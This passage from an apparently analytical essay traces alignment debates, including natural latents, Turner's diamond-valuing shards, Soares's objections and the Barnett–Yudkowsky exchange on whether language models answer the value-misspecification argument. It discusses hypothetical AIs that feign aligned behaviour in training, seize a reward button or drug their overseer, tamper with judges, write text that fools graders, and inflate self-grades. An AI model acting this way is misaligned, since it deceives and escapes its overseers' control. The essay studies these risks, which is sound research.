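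Many variables that people care about meet the condition only with the right choice of observations. In the earlier example of smiling strangers, about 0.60 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about a stranger's happiness remains after seeing one photograph, so happiness is far from a natural latent over two photographs. With two batches of 20 photographs, less than 0.01 bits remain after seeing either batch alone, so happiness is very nearly a natural latent over the two batches.

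The same example shows why agreement matters. Its two viewers make the same prediction about any single photograph, but for a pair of photographs of one stranger, the first gives a 42.5% chance that both show a smile and the second gives 35.5%. The theorem doesn't apply to their concepts of happiness until more photographs have settled which of them is right.

This limits how far the theorem can resolve Wentworth's dilemma, which arose because an AI may predict the world better than a person does. A medieval physician and an AI with modern medicine disagree about what happens to a patient after bloodletting, so the theorem can't guarantee a translation of "balanced humours" from those observations. The two might still agree about other things, such as whether the patient is breathing in the morning and at noon, and concepts that depend only on those things have a better chance of being translated.

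Even a guaranteed translation may not give people what they meant. Suppose a man believes that a ghost in his attic is either calm or angry, and that its mood causes the noises he hears on two nights. He can tell the mood from either night's noise. The AI makes exactly the same predictions about the noises, but attributes them to a loose shutter. All the theorem's conditions hold, so the ghost's mood is a function of the state of the shutter. An AI that used this translation would fix the shutter to calm the ghost. The man cared about the ghost, but he would get a quiet house, which may be only part of what he wanted.

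### Learning to value diamonds

ARC and Wentworth both kept the older assumption that a goal is stated in one model and someone has to translate it into another. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, described how an agent might come to value diamonds without anyone stating or translating that goal. He called the account a plausible story with many invented details. He counted the outcome as a success if the agent makes a great many diamonds, even if it kills everyone.

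The engineers first train a network to predict a large amount of data that includes diamonds, and then to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. If the natural abstractions hypothesis is right, the network will represent diamonds much as people do by the end of this training. The engineers then start rewarding it for approaching diamonds, and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object put in the diamond's place.

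Turner expected training to strengthen whichever existing concept best separated the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. Since the network already represents "diamond", the easiest change is to connect that concept to movement. He called the resulting influence on the agent's decisions a "shard", and expected an agent to have many, each active only in some situations. This doesn't require anyone to decide how pure a diamond must be. The agent heads for typical diamonds, just as people can like diamonds without ever having defined them.

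Turner offers a different answer to the problem of the strawberry and the button. A concept such as "whatever gets rewarded" would fit the training data at least as well as "diamond". But on this account, the agent hasn't yet learned about its training process early in training, so it lacks that concept. By the time it acquires the concept, "diamond" already guides its behaviour and earns the rewards, so training keeps strengthening "diamond". A few mistaken rewards do little harm, because they strengthen stray habits without replacing the main one.

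The argument works only if the order in which a network learns things has a lasting effect. A commenter on the post doubted this for very large networks, because each training step changes such a network only slightly and may strengthen every concept that would have helped, including "whatever gets rewarded", instead of building on the one that came first. ARC makes no assumption about order in its worst case either. Researchers can test this with experiments, and Turner thought they could check the early stages by examining the insides of much weaker networks.

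He also thought the agent would not look for a fake that triggered its diamond concept more strongly than any real stone, because it would judge that plan by its present concern for diamonds and see that the plan produced none. Similarly, someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't want a vivid daydream about them. Dewey's observation-utility agent had protected its goal in much the same way.

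### Soares's objections

In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares (2022) doubted that this training would produce a capable agent that valued diamonds. Tasks that require hard thinking would also reward understanding the world and using memory efficiently, and the agent might come to value those for their own sake. Even its diamond-related goals might be about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Once the agent could reflect on its conflicting goals, the outcome would depend on how it resolved the conflicts, and Soares saw no reason to expect "make diamonds" to prevail.

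Turner answered that the agent could have such goals *in addition to* a strong concern for diamonds. If that concern was strong when the agent settled its final goals, it would reject any settlement that led to no diamonds. He agreed that the concern might not form properly and called this one of the main ways his story could fail. His reply is persuasive for an agent that already cares about actual diamonds, but Soares's point about glittering stones is that training may never produce such an agent.

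They also disagreed about what the diamond problem was for. Soares said that MIRI had posed it to learn how, in general, to aim a mind at a chosen target, even with unlimited computing power, and that a training recipe that happened to work would not teach anyone this. Turner thought that an agent devoted to maximising one quantity was an unnatural thing to try to build, and that MIRI had chosen the wrong exercise. He compared his recipe to advising someone to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though the adviser can't say how the trained network will recognise anything.

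Turner's list of open questions included de Blanc's original question. An agent may spend its training believing it is a robot in a room and value being near diamonds, then learn it is a program running on servers in several places at once. Turner didn't know whether "near" would still mean anything to the agent, or what the agent would do with the diamonds if the word had lost its meaning.

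## 2023 to 2026: Whether language models answered the early argument

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions and usually did what its users meant, even when they worded a request badly. Readers of Yudkowsky's early essays began to ask whether he and his colleagues at MIRI should now consider alignment easier than they had said. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that they should.

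### A function that programmers can call

Barnett's claim was about an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Arbital called the task of obtaining such a function the value identification problem, or "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent". Barnett rejected a popular version of the argument, in which MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand human values and GPT-4 had proved MIRI wrong. He accepted that MIRI's researchers had always expected a superintelligence to understand people and thought that getting it to care would be a further difficulty.

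An AI can understand human values without being a function of this kind, because it might lie when asked about an outcome, or not answer at all. A programmer could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a usable answer. Barnett expected later models, which would handle images as well as text, to do this well enough to serve as the function. He didn't claim that GPT-4 wanted good outcomes, or that it had solved the problem completely.

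One could object that an ordinary person's judgement isn't good enough for a superintelligence to act on. Barnett answered that the 2007 essay on wishes had measured human values by "all the judgments you would make", and that these are an ordinary person's judgements. Yudkowsky had also written more recently that by alignment he meant an AI that doesn't kill everyone, not one with perfect values.

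A person given instructions can fail either because the instructions leave something out or because the person doesn't want to obey. Barnett argued that MIRI had called both problems hard for AI. His main example was a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Soares then said that most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and in correctly connecting an optimiser to the result.

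### Knowing and wanting

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He said nobody knew how to make an AI want any particular thing, and that the complexity of human values made that unsolved problem worse. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but wouldn't make it possible to build.

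Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why it should be harder to instil goals in an AI than knowledge. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, and the reasoning that fixes them in one subject tends to help in others. An AI with the wrong goal can predict just as well as one with the right goal. Bensinger applied this to the diamond maximizer. If training produces an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, and it works out that making diamonds for now is the best way to get what it wants, it will do as well in training as an AI that wants diamonds. An AI that had come to like carbon atoms would also be under no extra pressure to acquire the rest of the goal.

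A commenter objected that engineers decide which errors training penalises. If half the training examples reward good behaviour, training penalises bad behaviour as much as false beliefs. Later training can also correct finer mistakes, for example by teaching a model that has learned never to lie that some lies are justified. This is a good answer about behaviour, but the AI that wants digits of pi behaves perfectly throughout. The objection works only if training tends to produce the goal that the behaviour suggests, a point Turner and Soares had disagreed about a year earlier.

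Another exchange concerned program length. With GPT-4 available, a program can use a very short instruction to ask it what is good. A critic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Defenders answered that a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, while a language model built into the AI could use everything the AI knew. That is a real advantage, but the rest of the AI still has to act on the answer.

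### The note of May 2024

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and that he would have used an AI as his example if the essay had been about what AIs can't do. He said the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters to a larger argument about what an AI would have to want.

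Barnett answered in a comment below the essay. He couldn't tell whether the note was about him, but he had never read the essay that way. He argued that if programmers had a reliable function for rating outcomes, they would no longer have to make an AI care about human values in all their complexity, only about "this function", which is simple to refer to.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as a physical thing, such as a person pressing a button. The AI could then drug the person or seize the button. This is the same problem as that of the strawberry and the observer. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than producing it, and simpler tools could help them check.

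### What the early texts support

Each side can find support in the 2007 essay. Yudkowsky wrote that "the only safe genie is a genie that shares all your judgment criteria", which is about what the genie values. Nothing in the essay suggests that a powerful mind couldn't learn those criteria. But the story is about someone who can't express their wish in terms the pump will accept, and the wish grows into a "giant lookup table" as they try. It was reasonable to read that as a warning about writing goals for machines. A reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI.

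Texts from the next ten years support Barnett more directly. In *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), Bensinger argued that programmers must write an AI's goal when neither they nor the AI fully understand human values. The AI may later understand exactly what they meant, but it will still pursue what they wrote. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". An Arbital page called for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's value, and added that having one "probably solves the whole problem". The page reported that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for learning such a function had failed immediately.

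Bensinger told Barnett that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered an explicit value function an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett replied by quoting the Arbital page, which is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement.

The same texts also support Yudkowsky's claim that he and his colleagues never relied on AIs failing to understand people. MIRI's technical agenda warned that an AI smart enough to work out its makers' intentions might still not share them. Its example was people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives. The abstract of Soares's paper on value learning contains a similar warning.

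Much of the disagreement depends on whether machines understand language well before they become superintelligent. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected machines to handle language this well so long before superintelligence. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If understanding comes that late, programmers have to specify a goal without a machine's help. Language models made that help available earlier. Barnett was right that this removes a difficulty MIRI had taken seriously, but his quotations don't show that MIRI thought it was the main one.

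Yudkowsky called language models a small reason for optimism, because engineers might find a way to put readable sentences at the centre of an AI's thinking. He thought the general success of deep learning was a much larger reason for pessimism, because deep learning produces systems whose workings are hard to understand.

### Predicting, stating and aiming

Three achievements are easy to confuse: predicting people's judgements, stating those judgements on request, and having a goal that refers to what the judgements are about. Suppose engineers reward an AI when viewers approve of its photographs of strangers. The AI might predict perfectly which photographs the viewers will like, and correctly say no when asked whether it is good to paint smiles on unhappy people. It could still paint the smiles if its goal refers to the viewers' approval rather than the strangers' happiness.

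The early texts differ on which of these they treat as hard:

| Text | Predicting judgements | Stating judgements | A goal about the things judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) | Not discussed | Hard for a person to do in full | Needed for a safe genie, but no method given |
| De Blanc's paper on ontological crises (2011) | Not discussed | Assumed, since a programmer assigns the utilities | Hard after the agent changes its model |
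| *Diamond maximizer* (2015) | Not needed | Easy, since diamond has a short definition | Hard even with unlimited computing power |
| *The Pointers Problem* (2020) | Possible, but copies what people overlook | Gives people's estimates, which may be wrong | Hard, and sometimes impossible |

GPT-4 made progress on stating judgements, so it is mainly relevant to the 2007 essay and Arbital's value identification problem, and much less to the other three.

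Even as a function for rating outcomes, GPT-4 differed from the one Arbital had asked for. Arbital's function took a physical description of the universe as its input, whereas GPT-4 took words, and somebody had to make sure the words were true. Let *w* be the state of the world, *d*(*w*) the report about it that reaches the judge, and *J* the judge's score. An AI that tries to get high scores picks the action *a* that maximises

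E[*J*(*d*(*w*)) | *a*].

A system optimizing for a high score from a judge *J* can raise its score by improving the world or by corrupting the report that *J* evaluates. Even a flawless judge that would condemn the theft of a diamond will give full marks to a false report that the diamond is still in the vault. ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge aimed to get a true report, which a better *J* doesn't provide.

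In the discussion, a commenter raised a related concern by asking how much of GPT-4's success would carry over to a robot. A robot has to recognise people in order to avoid hurting them, and keep recognising them as technology changes what people are like. It also has more opportunities than a chatbot to exploit any gap between its values and human ones. Another commenter was more optimistic, because he thought that putting human values into words loses little of their content.

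Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, asked Barnett how he would use the function. Barnett's rough plan was to have a later model score the results of another AI's work, and to train that AI on the scores. He thought the general strategy had a better than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction, but its success also depended on solving other problems, such as getting the trained AI to adopt the intended objective.

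Kokotajlo wanted to know which objective that was. The AI might aim for outcomes that the judge calls good, in which case it would gain by tampering with the judge. Or it might aim for outcomes that the judge would call good if it were working normally, which rules out tampering. But if an AI with this second objective read a paper containing harmful text that tricks a normally working judge into giving a high score, it would write that text, while an AI that aimed for outcomes that really are good would not. Barnett had chosen the second objective. Kokotajlo thought it might conceivably be enough for safety, but he was sceptical.

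### Wentworth's physics simulator

Wentworth joined the same discussion and called *The Pointers Problem* his best attempt so far to explain the difficulty, though still a mediocre one. He gave the example of a simulator of the physics of the whole universe, much like the molecule-level software in *Alignment as Translation*. The simulator could predict what people would write in answer to any moral question, because it would simulate the people and their keyboards. But finding human values among its particles would be as hard as finding them in the physics of the real world.

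In Wentworth's view, engineers first need a mind that contains a concept closely matching the human one, in a form that other parts of the mind can refer to. They must then make the mind's search for plans aim at that concept. Good answers to questions don't show that they have done either. Wentworth also warned against optimising hard for the answers themselves, because what people say about morality isn't the same as what they value.

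The simulator illustrates the logical point well, but GPT-4 was nothing like it. Wentworth had already agreed that systems with limited computing power would often use higher-level concepts, and his work on natural latents gives some reason to expect those concepts to match human ones. If they do, engineers are closer to meeting his first requirement than the simulator suggests, though they still have to meet the second.

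### How much does complexity matter?

Barnett's short instruction, "maximise this function", doesn't show that human values are simple, because a program that calls GPT-4 is short only if GPT-4 itself is left out. A commenter estimated that the model was about 1,000 times the size of the human genome. Yudkowsky had attributed human motives to evolution, so by his account they should fit in much less space than GPT-4 takes up. It was therefore no surprise that so large a model could represent them. A very small model that judged outcomes equally well would be evidence against the complexity thesis. Barnett agreed that the simplicity of values hadn't been his main point.

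The description of human values has become short only when a good model of the world is given. Its length is written *K*(*U* | *M*), where *M* is the model. One commenter thought that even this was the wrong quantity, because a better model shortens the description of every goal, and that the intended goal should instead be compared with others that fit the training equally well. Suppose, with invented figures, that picking out human values in a model takes 1,000 bits and picking out "whatever gets high ratings" takes 900. If training favours a goal of *k* bits in proportion to 2^(−*k*), it favours the ratings goal by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The factor is the same if a better model reduces the figures to 300 and 200 bits.

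These numbers depend on the assumption that training favors short descriptions. In practice, the outcome also depends on the order in which a network learns things, as Turner had stressed, and engineers can change the training data. But the example explains how GPT-4 could make human values much easier to refer to without making an AI any more likely to adopt them.

A reader of the 2007 essay questioned the role of complexity. An AI that got its goal by chance would be very unlikely to share human values, whether they took a billion bits to describe or only 100. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on the claim that engineers can't control an AI's goal, and if they can't, the complexity of human values adds little to the argument. Complexity would matter more if engineers had partial control, enough to instil a simple goal but not a complicated one. That seems closer to what Yudkowsky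 had in mind when he said complexity made the problem harder.

### Stating values and acting on them

Barnett restated his case about a year later and admitted that he had been careless with his language. He now emphasised the function less and behaviour more. He wrote that people on LessWrong around 2015 had commonly imagined an AI that follows a flawed goal literally, whereas language models generally do what the user means.

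Some of his critics accepted this. One wrote that current language models do care about people's preferences in a sense, and that the question had always been whether powerful AIs would care *robustly*. An AI that cared robustly wouldn't care about competing things such as prediction accuracy, would apply its values correctly in new situations, and would keep them under much stronger optimisation. This critic would be more optimistic if developers made models resist jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, without filtering inputs or outputs. Others asked how anyone could know that a model was only predicting preferences and didn't have them. For example, training had made models less inclined to flatter users, and they counted this as evidence of some control over what models want.

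Ordinary conversations are weak evidence either way. Developers trained GPT-4 partly on people's ratings of its answers, and in most conversations a helpful answer is also the one people rate highly. A model that aimed at ratings would therefore behave almost exactly like one that aimed to help. The warm-room machine raised the same difficulty when it had no arm and no access to its memory. A better test would ask a model to judge some action, then give it a task in which that action raises its score and nobody appears to be watching. Failing would show a gap between the model's stated judgment and its behavior, but passing would be less conclusive because a weak model may not notice the opportunity.

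Africa and Ting's experiment is relevant to Barnett's plan because rewarding a model for its own grades pushed those grades far above the measured accuracy of its summaries. The model was small and graded its own work, and the task did not involve morality, so a strong, separate judge might do much better. Still, the experiment shows that a judgement can become much less informative once a system is trained to make it more favourable.

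By 2025 the main pessimistic argument began with how AIs are trained rather than with writing down a goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that current training methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rated behaviour. They argued that what such an AI wanted most would be nearly worthless to people, and that a superintelligent one would be able to get it. This argument does not depend on whether a language model can state human values, or on how long a description of them would be. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay written in response, accepts that the concern is serious but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky does. The early texts mostly took for granted the question in its title, which is how closely an AI's motives have to resemble human ones before people can live safely alongside it.
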